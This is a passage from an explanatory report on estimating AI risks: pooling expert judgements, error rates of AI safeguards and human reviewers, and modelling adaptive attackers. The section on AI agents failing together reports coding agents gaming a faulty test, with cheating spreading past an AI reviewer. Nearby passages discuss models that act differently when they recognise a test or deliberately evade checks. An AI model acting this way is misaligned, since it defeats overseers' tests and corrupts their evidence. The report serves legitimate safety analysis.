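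The analyst then multiplies each expert's calibration score by an informativeness score, which rewards narrow ranges. If Alice and Bob are equally informative, Alice gets about 18 times Bob's weight. In the full version, experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the best score on the seed questions.

### Whether performance weighting works

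The evidence for Cooke's model is weaker than it first appears. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts a comparison by Cooke and a colleague across 45 studies. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of them, and in 27 they also beat the single best expert. However, the comparison measured success by calibration times informativeness, the same quantity that determines the weights. It also scored each method on the seed questions used to set the weights, so it was a poor test of performance on new questions.

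Results on new questions are more mixed. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulates panels of eight experts with 20 seed questions. With the optimised cutoff, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the panel did little or no better than equal weights on new questions. Without the cutoff, performance weights reduced the error score by 13% to 19%. The scores seem to contain useful information, but excluding most of the panel loses much of the benefit.

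*Chimeric forecasting* (2022) found that weighting forecasts of COVID-19 deaths by performance improved a combination of computer models but made a combination of human forecasts worse. The pattern reversed when the researchers used a different method to fill in missing forecasts.

Williams and colleagues compared Cooke's model, the Sheffield framework and equal weights on the same ten seed questions. The experts were three specialists in motor neurone disease who were helping to plan a clinical trial. To score Cooke's model on each question, the researchers set the weights using the other nine.

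| Measure | Sheffield framework | Cooke's model | Equal weights | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the median (lower is better) | 18.8 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 2,939.8 | 26.9 | 24.7 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 34.9 | 36.3 | 37.3 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 40.2 |
| Quadratic score (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Cooke's model had the most accurate medians, and the Sheffield framework did best on the two scores that cover the whole distribution. The Sheffield estimates had an advantage because the experts had already answered the same questions alone. The study used only three experts and ten questions, so another study could easily rank the methods differently.

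Expert 1's results show how much the weights can depend on a few questions. Cooke's model gave this expert no weight and split the total almost equally between the other two. Without the four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of percentages, Expert 1 would have received the largest weight of the three, 0.45. Expert 1's answers to those four questions had stood out, but this expert's views moved closer to the others' when the group discussed them, so the unfamiliar scale may have been the problem.

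More seed questions would help, but Williams and colleagues cite a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. For AI, it is also unclear what to ask. An analyst can test security experts on last year's ransomware payments, but nobody knows whether doing well on such questions makes someone good at estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe. Equal weights are a reasonable default under these conditions. Analysts who have a good set of seed questions can use the results to adjust the weights without removing any experts.

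### Pooling the answers

Even when an analyst gives experts equal weight, they have to choose a formula for combining the estimates. Suppose one expert puts the probability of a disaster at 1% and another at 20%. A linear pool takes the ordinary average, which is 10.5%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the experts' odds are 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101 and 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives 0.0503. Converting back to a probability gives 0.0503/1.0503, or about 4.8%, less than half the linear average.

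The high estimate dominates a linear pool. If the sceptical expert lowered their estimate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, the average would fall only from 10.5% to 10.0%. The geometric mean of odds would fall from 4.8% to 0.5%, because it gives very low estimates great influence. If any expert answers "zero", the geometric mean is zero regardless of the other estimates.

Linear pooling makes sense when the experts have rival accounts of how the world works and the analyst thinks each is equally likely to be right. If one account implies a probability of 1% and the other 20%, the pooled probability is 10.5%. The geometric mean makes more sense when the experts share an account but judge its strength imperfectly, so that each is as likely to overstate the odds fourfold as to understate them fourfold. In the online discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay that pools survey estimates, one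 commenter considered the geometric mean a good default for forecasters of similar standing, with several exceptions. The commenter also noted that the philosopher Toby Ord had been a prominent critic of an earlier argument for it.

The formulas also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose the experts learn something that is ten times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it is not. Both should multiply their odds by ten, which raises their probabilities to about 9% and 71%. The geometric mean of the odds then gives 33%, whether the analyst pools before or after the update. The linear pool gives 40% if the experts update first and 54% if the analyst pools first. These two results differ because the evidence also favours the expert who gave the disaster a higher probability, and an analyst who keeps the weights equal ignores this.

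Neither formula shows why the experts disagree. In SaferAI's malware study, Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real attacks involve many messy, connected problems, so solving isolated puzzles was weak evidence of being able to carry one out. For the fourth puzzle, the final estimates were 60%, 55% and 60% in Group A, and both were 33% in Group B.

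The linear pool of these five figures is 48.2%, and the geometric mean of odds is 48.0%. The choice of formula hardly matters in the middle of the scale, but both results fall in a gap between two groups of experts' estimates. A study of people attempting realistic attacks with and without AI might show that one group was right, which would move the estimate towards 58% or 33%. Someone deciding whether to pay for that study needs to know about the split.

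Discussion among the experts widened the gap between the groups' averages on this puzzle from about 18 percentage points to 25. Agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence that its members are right, since the same people might have agreed on a different answer in another group.

Experts' estimates can be pooled at each step of a model or only at the final result. Suppose the 1% came from two steps of 10% each, and the 20% from steps of 50% and 40%. Averaging the steps gives 30% and 25%, which multiply to 7.5%, while averaging the final results gives 10.5%. Pooling by step combines the two experts' accounts into one that neither believes. Murray, Barrett and colleagues avoid this by taking all the inputs for each run of the model from a single expert chosen at random. Over many runs, this amounts to a linear pool of the experts' complete models.

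### Asking for the outcome directly

Some researchers ask experts for the probability of the catastrophe itself, without using a model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example, a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. A harm counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something like the collapse of democracy worldwide.

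If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). If they instead took practical, cost-effective precautions, the average was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

The study's design probably raised these high figures. The experts rated only the risks they considered themselves qualified to judge, and people often specialise in a danger because it worries them. Of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey, and the more concerned may have been more willing to reply. The answer format could also have raised the averages, because an unsure expert who spread the points evenly over the five levels would have given catastrophe 20%, close to the highest averages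 in the study.

The definition of catastrophe also covers events as different as a $100 billion loss from false information and a pandemic that kills millions. Saeri and colleagues warn that the averages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. They also advise against combining the 18 risks into an overall probability, because the risks overlap and the experts never estimated one. The headline on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less carefully worded and says that the 18 areas "carry" a probability of at least 10%.

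The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035, so their medians imply a probability of roughly 31% by then. The experts in the Delphi study gave several individual risks around 20% by 2030, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. The studies are not strictly comparable, since the Delphi definition includes political and social harms and its figures are means, which a few high answers can pull up. Still, these differences can't easily explain the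 whole gap.

For a far worse catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, the institute's experts gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits the later dates, but for 2030 the increase is about twelvefold.

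Saeri and colleagues also cite the 2023 report of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and give its estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI this century as roughly 3%. They add that in research on long-range forecasting, domain experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. But superforecasters gave the higher figure on the institute's 2026 question about an event that kills 50 people, so the difference between the two groups seems to depend on how extreme the outcome is.

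### Many narrow questions or one direct question

In 2026, Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher who had reviewed SaferAI's malware study, questioned online the value of its narrow questions. He suspected that security experts would estimate the yearly damage better if SaferAI described an AI model to them and asked for the figure directly. Jakub Kryś replied for SaferAI that experts in its workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that consensus was easier to reach on them.

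Roger thought the point about consensus counted against the method. If experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total damage, he argued, they must disagree about how to combine the answers. SaferAI would be hiding that disagreement inside a model it had chosen itself and that most of the experts might reject. Kryś answered that experts asked for a total may be imagining different scenarios. With narrow questions, everyone considers the same scenario, so any remaining disagreement is about the probabilities.

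Some experimental evidence supports Kryś's position. A standard textbook, *Uncertain Judgements*, cites studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996 as evidence that breaking a question into parts improves people's estimates. Kryś acknowledged that the studies were old and might not apply to SaferAI's kind of model. He also said it was unclear whether the improvement remains once the answers are combined.

Roger's main worry was that the combination leaves out how criminals and companies respond to changes. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more criminals will attempt them, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. An expert asked for total damage can take both effects into account, while a model that multiplies separately estimated inputs includes them only if someone builds them in. Murray, Barrett and colleagues had already accepted a version of this argument. They note that dividing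 a step into specific pathways will inevitably miss some possibilities that an expert might have allowed for in a broader estimate.

Kryś agreed that the models were too static but doubted that direct questions would do better, because they require experts to keep track of all these effects in their heads. A direct answer also doesn't show which part of an attack contributes most to the risk, which a company needs to know when choosing defences. Roger saw the value of having experts explain their reasoning, and wanted data from narrow questions to inform an overall judgement, not determine it. He also raised a third option, in which one well-informed group makes its best estimate without a formal elicitation.

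Researchers could compare direct estimates with models built from narrow questions by using both to forecast cybercrime losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in these losses to the FBI in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicted $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. A model could forecast the same total, and the FBI's figures would show which forecast was closer. Kryś said that SaferAI would like to try both approaches and use the direct estimates to find out where its models are unrealistic, but had so far lacked the experts' time and the money to pay them.

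## Estimating how often AI components and their overseers fail

The event tree for the coding agent used invented failure rates of 5% for the permission check and 10% for the human reviewer. A real company could ask experts for these rates, but it would do better to measure them. An analyst can look up how often a type of pump fails to start, but there is no such record for a new AI model or the person who reviews its work. Nuclear analysts had the same problem with control-room operators and developed human reliability analysis to deal with it.

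### Putting a number on human error

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in a 1983 handbook. The analyst splits a task into steps, gives each step an error probability and combines the probabilities in an event tree. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) describes the process in detail. The company's reviewer, for example, might have to open the full command instead of relying on the summary, read correctly which database it affects, and press the right button. If the reviewer gets these steps wrong 5%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, the chance of getting all three right is 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.999, or about 94%. The error rate is therefore about 6%, mostly from not opening the full command.

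THERP takes a lot of work, and later methods skip most of its task breakdown. SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, has two base error rates, 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The analyst multiplies the base rate by factors for eight conditions, including stress, complexity, training and the quality of the display.

Deciding whether a command is destructive is a diagnosis, so the reviewer starts at 0.01. Suppose the analyst judges that stress is high (×2), the task is moderately complex (×2) and the display is poor (×10), because it shows the agent's summary more prominently than the command. The combined multiplier *M* is 40, which gives 0.4. When three or more conditions are worse than normal, SPAR-H has a correction that keeps the result below 1:

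error rate = 0.01 × *M* / (0.01 × (*M* − 1) + 1) = 0.4 / 1.39 = 0.29

If the analyst instead rates the display as "missing or misleading", the next rating down, the display's multiplier is 50. *M* becomes 200 and the estimate rises from 29% to 67%, although the reviewer and the screen are the same.

HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), a British method from the 1980s, works similarly but lets the analyst apply part of a multiplier. A quick, routine task has a base error rate of 2%, and a shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11. If the analyst judges that 40% of that effect is present, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the error rate is 10%.

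### Comparing predictions with real crews

The NRC's 2014 *International HRA Empirical Study* compared predictions of operator failure with how operators performed. Fourteen licensed crews worked through emergencies in a reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, almost all using different methods, predicted how likely the crews were to fail at each important action. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analysed their performance did not see the predictions.

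In one scenario, a tube burst in a steam generator, and the crew had to identify and isolate that generator. All 14 crews succeeded. In a harder version, the radiation readings that normally help identify the generator had also failed, and only 7 of the 14 crews succeeded. The required action was the same both times, so an error rate for "isolating a steam generator" means little unless the analyst also describes the circumstances.

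Even without the highest and lowest estimate for each action, the analysts' estimates spanned a factor of about 100 in the burst-tube scenarios and about ten in the scenarios where the steam generators lost their water supply. No method was consistently cautious, which undermines the practice of using a supposedly cautious method to screen out minor risks. Many teams also underestimated how likely crews were to fail at the hardest actions. One team gave a 2.5% chance of failure for an action at which every crew failed, because it assumed that the crews would have nothing left to diagnose once they had opened the right procedure.

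A follow-up at an American plant separated the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014) report in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* that nine teams predicted the performance of four crews, with at least two teams using each main method. Teams using the same method mostly produced estimates within a factor of ten of each other, and SPAR-H gave the least consistent results. Liao and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to choices that the methods leave open, such as how finely to divide a task and whether to assume that someone will notice the error. All the teams correctly identified the easiest action, but the error rates they estimated for it differed widely.

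If the reviewer's error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 30%, the original event tree gives between 0.0003 and 0.003 permanent losses a year, a tenfold range that matters a great deal to the company.

### When the first check has already failed

The error rate of a second check also depends on whether the first one has failed. The Bayesian network for the coding agent accounted for this with a table of test results, which a company may not have. As a shortcut, an analyst using THERP chooses one of five levels of dependence. In the following table, *k* is the second check's error rate when it is independent of the first. The last column assumes that the first check also has an error rate of 1%.

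| Dependence | Second check's error rate after a first failure | If *k* is 1% | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 50% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

Each formula is a weighted average of *k* and 1, the probability of certain failure. With low dependence, certain failure gets a weight of only 5%, but when *k* is 1%, this makes a joint failure about six times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent. The 5% weight also limits the benefit of a better second check. Cutting *k* from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the error rate after a first failure only from 6% to 5%.

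Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for these weights and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Using data from student operators on a simplified simulator, Yang and Park made preliminary estimates of between 20% and 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures, and the list includes only pairs with at least one joint failure, which would push the figures up.

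The Halden results, by contrast, show crews recovering after a first failure. When the steam generators lost their water supply and some level readings were wrong, 7 of 10 crews failed to start emergency cooling before the generators dried out, but all seven then started it in time to prevent core damage. Most of the analysts had used THERP's approach to dependence and predicted far more second failures. The crews had received new information between the two actions. The NRC's newer dependence model therefore considers how a first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. For the company, this is a reason to give the reviewer information that the permission check did not have, such as a list of the files a command would delete.

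### AI agents that fail together

AI agents' failures can depend very strongly on one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and told them not to write code just to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 4% of agents cheated when the record held only honest work, and 94% when it showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In THERP's terms, this is a dependence of about 94%.

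Vaid also added an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record, 34% cheated anyway. An analyst who looked only at the reviewer's error rate would judge the safeguard excellent, although it did little to stop the cheating from spreading.

Agents could pass the faulty test only by cheating, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary programming. The models also differed greatly, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

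Ordinary mistakes overlap too, even when the models cannot see each other's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so better models may not be better at checking other models.

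Using different models helps to some extent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models were more varied, but still failed the same tests far more often than if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites an older experiment that found the same problem with human programmers, and explains that people with similar training tend to misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. The company might therefore buy its permission check from a different developer, but it should not multiply the two error rates as if they were independent.

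### What a clean test run proves

A company can test an AI component thousands of times, which nobody can do with a reactor crew. If the component fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If the failure rate were higher, at least 95% of runs of *n* trials would contain a failure, so when a run contains none, 3/*n* is an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

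A run of 300 clean trials therefore supports a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%, and a run of 3,000 supports a claim of at most 0.1%. To claim a rate of one in a million, the company would need three million clean trials. Small samples leave the rate very uncertain. All 14 Halden crews succeeded at one action, but the NRC's range for the true error rate still ran from 0.01% to 13%.

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined this limit for aircraft software that was supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. Supporting that claim with the formula above would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, more than 300,000 years on one machine. They also showed that, without other evidence, a program that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of lasting as long again.

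Developers can collect failure data faster by running many copies of an AI model at once, but the trials have to be independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of ten commands are closer to ten independent trials than to 3,000. The users matter too. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that the same model can be reliable for one person and unreliable for another.

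Tests are much less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and never misbehaves in those. Then only 300 of 3,000 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves in use, and the upper bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. Tests can also mislead when the model doesn't recognise them. Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone, so a developer who tested them one at a time would have badly underestimated how often they would cheat in a team.

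### How far the comparison with people goes

The most useful idea to borrow from human reliability analysis is that error rates depend on circumstances. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents in teams with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 cases when their instructions did not explain how work was accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they were told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and Vaid attributes the difference to that sentence. An analyst using SPAR-H would represent this as a multiplier of 7.5. Developers can measure such multipliers directly by giving a model the same task thousands of times under different conditions, whereas nuclear analysts have had to rely largely on judgement.

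The multipliers may not last, because a developer can replace a model much faster than a crew's skills change. When the record included one accepted cheat, cheating rose from 9% to 86% in one OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% in another, multipliers of about 10 and 3. A company that switches models would have to measure the multipliers again, and a test in which the old version had no failures gives little assurance about the new one.

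People also vary more than copies of a model do. The same misleading readings fooled only half of the Halden crews. If a misleading summary fools one copy of an AI reviewer, it will probably fool many of the others, so a company gains little by adding more copies. Human reliability analysis assumes that operators are trying to succeed. If a model were deliberately evading a check, its failures would concentrate where the check was weakest, and an average error rate would not predict them.

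Human error rates can also be used to assess conventional software. In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) estimate how often programmers introduce defects at each stage of development and how well reviews remove them. This works less well for an AI model, because most of its behaviour comes from training rather than from code that programmers wrote. Shorthill and colleagues use a separate method for control systems that include machine learning.

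### Reviewers who stop checking

AI affects the human reviewers who supervise it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of looking for independent evidence. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it.

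The best measurements that Stein cites come from medicine. In several studies, clinicians who saw automated advice changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In a large randomised study, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Biased advice that came with explanations still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points.

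Experience reduces the bias but does not remove it. In one set of simulator experiments, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, even though they had said they would not. Safety reviewers usually have more time than pilots, but after months with a system that is nearly always right, they may stop looking at the underlying evidence. Adding a second reviewer may not help, because teams in one experiment were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had missed.

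An analyst can include automation bias by estimating the reviewer's error rate only for cases where the AI is wrong. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes a formula that can include this rate. It calculates expected loss by multiplying the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the severity of the harm. Suppose the company buys a better permission check, which misses 1% of destructive commands instead of 5%. If the reviewer comes to trust the check and wrongly approves 50% of the commands it misses, instead of 10%, both safeguards still fail on 0.5% of destructive commands.

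The company could measure this effect by occasionally adding a harmless imitation of a destructive command to the reviewer's queue, marked as approved by the check. It would need many of these tests, since 30 correct rejections in a row would only support a claim that the error rate is below about 10%. The tests might also keep reviewers alert. Stein reports that pilots resist automation bias better when their training includes deliberate automation failures than when instructors only warn them that failures are possible.

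## Modelling attackers who choose and adapt

The error rates in a fault tree describe parts and people that are not looking for a way to cause harm. An attacker may wait until a safeguard is down, as a burglar may wait until the alarm is off. To include an attacker, an analyst has to predict what the attacker will choose to do.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

American agencies began applying PRA to terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Several of their methods for deciding what to protect rest on one formula:

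risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the loss from a successful attack. If a stadium has a 2% chance of being attacked this year, half of attacks would succeed, and a successful one would cost $10 million, the risk is 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $100,000 a year.

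Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula ignores correlations between the three factors. The stadium might host events on half of all days. On those days the crowd hides an attacker and there are more people to hurt, so an attack has a 90% chance of success and a successful one costs $18 million. On empty days the figures are 10% and $2 million. The averages are still 50% and $10 million, but the risk is $164,000 if the attack falls on a random day and $324,000 if the attacker picks an event day.

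Cox also argues that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that the risks of separate targets cannot simply be added together, and that a defender cannot use the scores to find the best way to divide a budget.

### Protecting one target moves the attack

In an invented example of the budget problem, a criminal gang attacks one of two hospitals each year and demands a ransom. It has chosen hospital A 80% of the time and hospital B 20%. Attacks succeed 60% of the time at A and 50% at B, and each success costs $10 million. The health ministry can spend its whole security budget on A, which would cut the success rate there to 10%, or split the budget, which would cut the rate to 35% at both.

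| Use of the budget | Expected yearly loss if the gang's habits stay the same | Expected yearly loss if the gang moves to the weaker hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No new protection | $5.8 million | $5.8 million |
| Everything on A | $1.8 million | $5.0 million |
| Split between A and B | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |

With fixed attack probabilities, protecting A appears to save $4 million a year. If the gang responds by attacking B every time, the saving is only $0.8 million, whereas splitting the budget would have saved $2.3 million. B's expected loss rises from $1 million to $5 million, but Hospital A would never notice the mistake because its expected loss falls from $4.8 million to zero.

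Some attackers cannot switch targets and others give up, so the real saving may lie between the two figures. But attackers look for weak points. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of a 2008 review, gives the example of Pan Am Flight 103, which a bomb destroyed in 1988. The bombers checked in their bag in Malta, on an airline with minimal security. Staff in Frankfurt and London did not inspect it because they assumed staff in Malta had.

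### The dispute over bioterrorism

The review examined a 2006 assessment by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would release them. The assessment used an event tree with up to 18 stages. It treated the terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities given by intelligence experts.

The National Research Council's review committee thought this was a fundamental mistake. It wrote that the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input", and that DHS should calculate it by modelling what terrorists want and what they can see of American defences. The committee also objected that the tree allowed for repeated attacks, although a first attack would change every assumption in it, and that DHS reported only relative risks, which hid how likely or how deadly any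 attack was. It advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it.

DHS (2008) replied that its experts had already taken the terrorists' goals and reasoning into account. It admitted one mathematical error, which it said had no effect on the results, and pointed out that a simpler analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of its rankings. It also made a good argument against the committee's alternatives, two of which assume that terrorists choose the most damaging attack. The US government could not always predict which attack that would be, even with a decade of sophisticated modelling, so terrorists probably could not either. A realistic model would need data on how much damage the terrorists *expected*, which DHS did not have.

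Ezell, Bennett and colleagues continued the defence in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They were not neutral, since Bennett had managed the assessment and two co-authors had written a technical note for DHS's reply. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is no different in this respect from earthquakes or reactor accidents.

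Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered that an attack depends on what the attacker knows. (Brown had sat on the committee.) In one of their examples, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and B has 60%, and either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or from each to 200,000. An attacker who can learn nothing more will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, they will switch to A the 40% of the time that B wouldn't. Concentrating on B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both saves 576,000.

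Another of their examples uses invented records of past attacks:

| | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both kinds of attacker succeed about twice as often with B as with A. A looks more dangerous in the last row only because elite attackers usually choose it. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against A, which could push elite attackers towards B and raise the overall success rate.

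A follow-up by Brown and Cox, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), adds that intelligence experts cannot account for knowledge they do not have. Their examples show that the formula can mislead a defender, but not how often it does. An expert may give a sensible probability for an attack on hospital A with its present defences. But the ministry cannot reuse that probability after improving those defences, so it is a poor guide to whether the improvement is worthwhile. Experts could give a separate probability for every possible set of defences, but there would soon be too many sets to ask about.

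### Calculating the attacker's choice

Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, proposed a way to calculate attack probabilities. For each possible attack, the analyst multiplies the attacker's own estimate of the chance of success by the value the attacker places on success. If the group attacks, the probability that it chooses a given attack is that attack's product divided by the sum of the products for all possible attacks. The probability that the group attacks at all is a separate figure.

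If the gang knows the success rates and values the two hospitals equally, A scores 6 and B scores 5, so the gang attacks A with a probability of 55% and B with a probability of 45%. After the ministry spends everything on A, the scores are 1 and 5. The gang then attacks B 83% of the time, and the expected loss is $4.3 million.

The analyst needs to know the group's intentions, preferences and beliefs, and Paté-Cornell and Guikema used fictitious numbers for these in their illustration. An attacker with settled preferences would choose the best option every time, not in proportion to the scores. Paté-Cornell and Guikema say that the proportions partly reflect the analyst's uncertainty about those preferences. But they also depend on how the analyst draws up the list, even when nothing about the targets has changed. If the analyst counts two wings of hospital B as separate targets, each with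 a score of 5, the original 45% probability of an attack on B rises to 63%.

Adversarial risk analysis handles this uncertainty more directly. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes how an analyst sets a probability distribution for each unknown about the attacker, such as what the attacker wants and how likely the attacker thinks each attack is to succeed. A computer draws a value from each distribution and finds the best attack for an attacker with those values. It repeats this thousands of times, and the analyst uses the share of draws in which an attack is best as the probability of that attack. The analyst does this for every defence the attacker might see and chooses the defence with the lowest expected loss. If 900 of 1,000 simulated gangs chose B after the ministry had protected A, the expected loss would be (0.1 × $1 million) + (0.9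 × $5 million) = $4.6 million, so splitting the budget would still be better.

The method takes a lot of work, especially if the attacker is also trying to predict the defender. The analyst then needs distributions for what the attacker believes about the defender's aims, and perhaps for what the attacker thinks the defender believes about the attacker. Banks and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people rarely reason more than two levels deep, which limits how many levels the analyst needs to model. The analyst may also misjudge how the attacker makes decisions. *A Bayesian-network-based cybersecurity adversarial risk analysis framework with numerical examples* (2021) points out that the recommended defence is best against the attacker the defender has predicted, who may differ from the real one.

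Classical game theory usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own. Banks and colleagues object that a game can have several equilibria, with no clear way to choose between them, and that real opponents are often less ruthless and calculating than the theory assumes. Defenders may therefore pay for protection they don't need.

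One of the National Research Council committee's alternatives is a similar model with three stages. The defender makes investments that the attacker can see, the attacker chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender limits the damage with whatever is already in place. The analyst must estimate the damage for each combination of defence and attack, but does not need to know the attacker's preferences. For the hospitals, the worst-case loss is $5 million if the ministry protects only A and $3.5 million if it splits the budget, so splitting it is the better choice under this model. Brown and Cox recommend a less extreme version, in which the defender lists the attack probabilities consistent with what they know and minimises the largest expected loss across that list.

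These methods are better at predicting which attack someone will choose than how many people will attack. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, splits the threat from people acting alone into the number of people with a given background, the share who have the necessary skills, the share who would avoid being stopped, and the share who would try in a given year, which lets an analyst estimate AI's effect on each separately. Righetti assumes that AI help would increase the share with the skills and, in two of three groups, double the share who would try. Among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, the share who would try rises from about 3 in 100 million to 6 in 100 million. Nobody can measure rates this low directly, and estimates of how many people would release a destructive computer worm have the same weakness.

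### AI-aided crime as a moving target

Criminals who want money respond to profit. In another invented example, criminals make 1,000 ransom attempts a year. Each attempt costs them $20,000 and has a 5% chance of bringing in $500,000, so the average profit is $5,000 per attempt. An AI model then raises the success rate to 8% and halves the cost of an attempt.

| | Attempts a year | Success rate | Average profit per attempt | Successful attacks a year |
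|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 5% | $5,000 | 50 |
| AI, with no other response | 1,000 | 8% | $30,000 | 80 |
| More criminals join in | 3,000 | 8% | $30,000 | 240 |
| Companies improve their defences | 1,000 | 3% | $5,000 | 30 |

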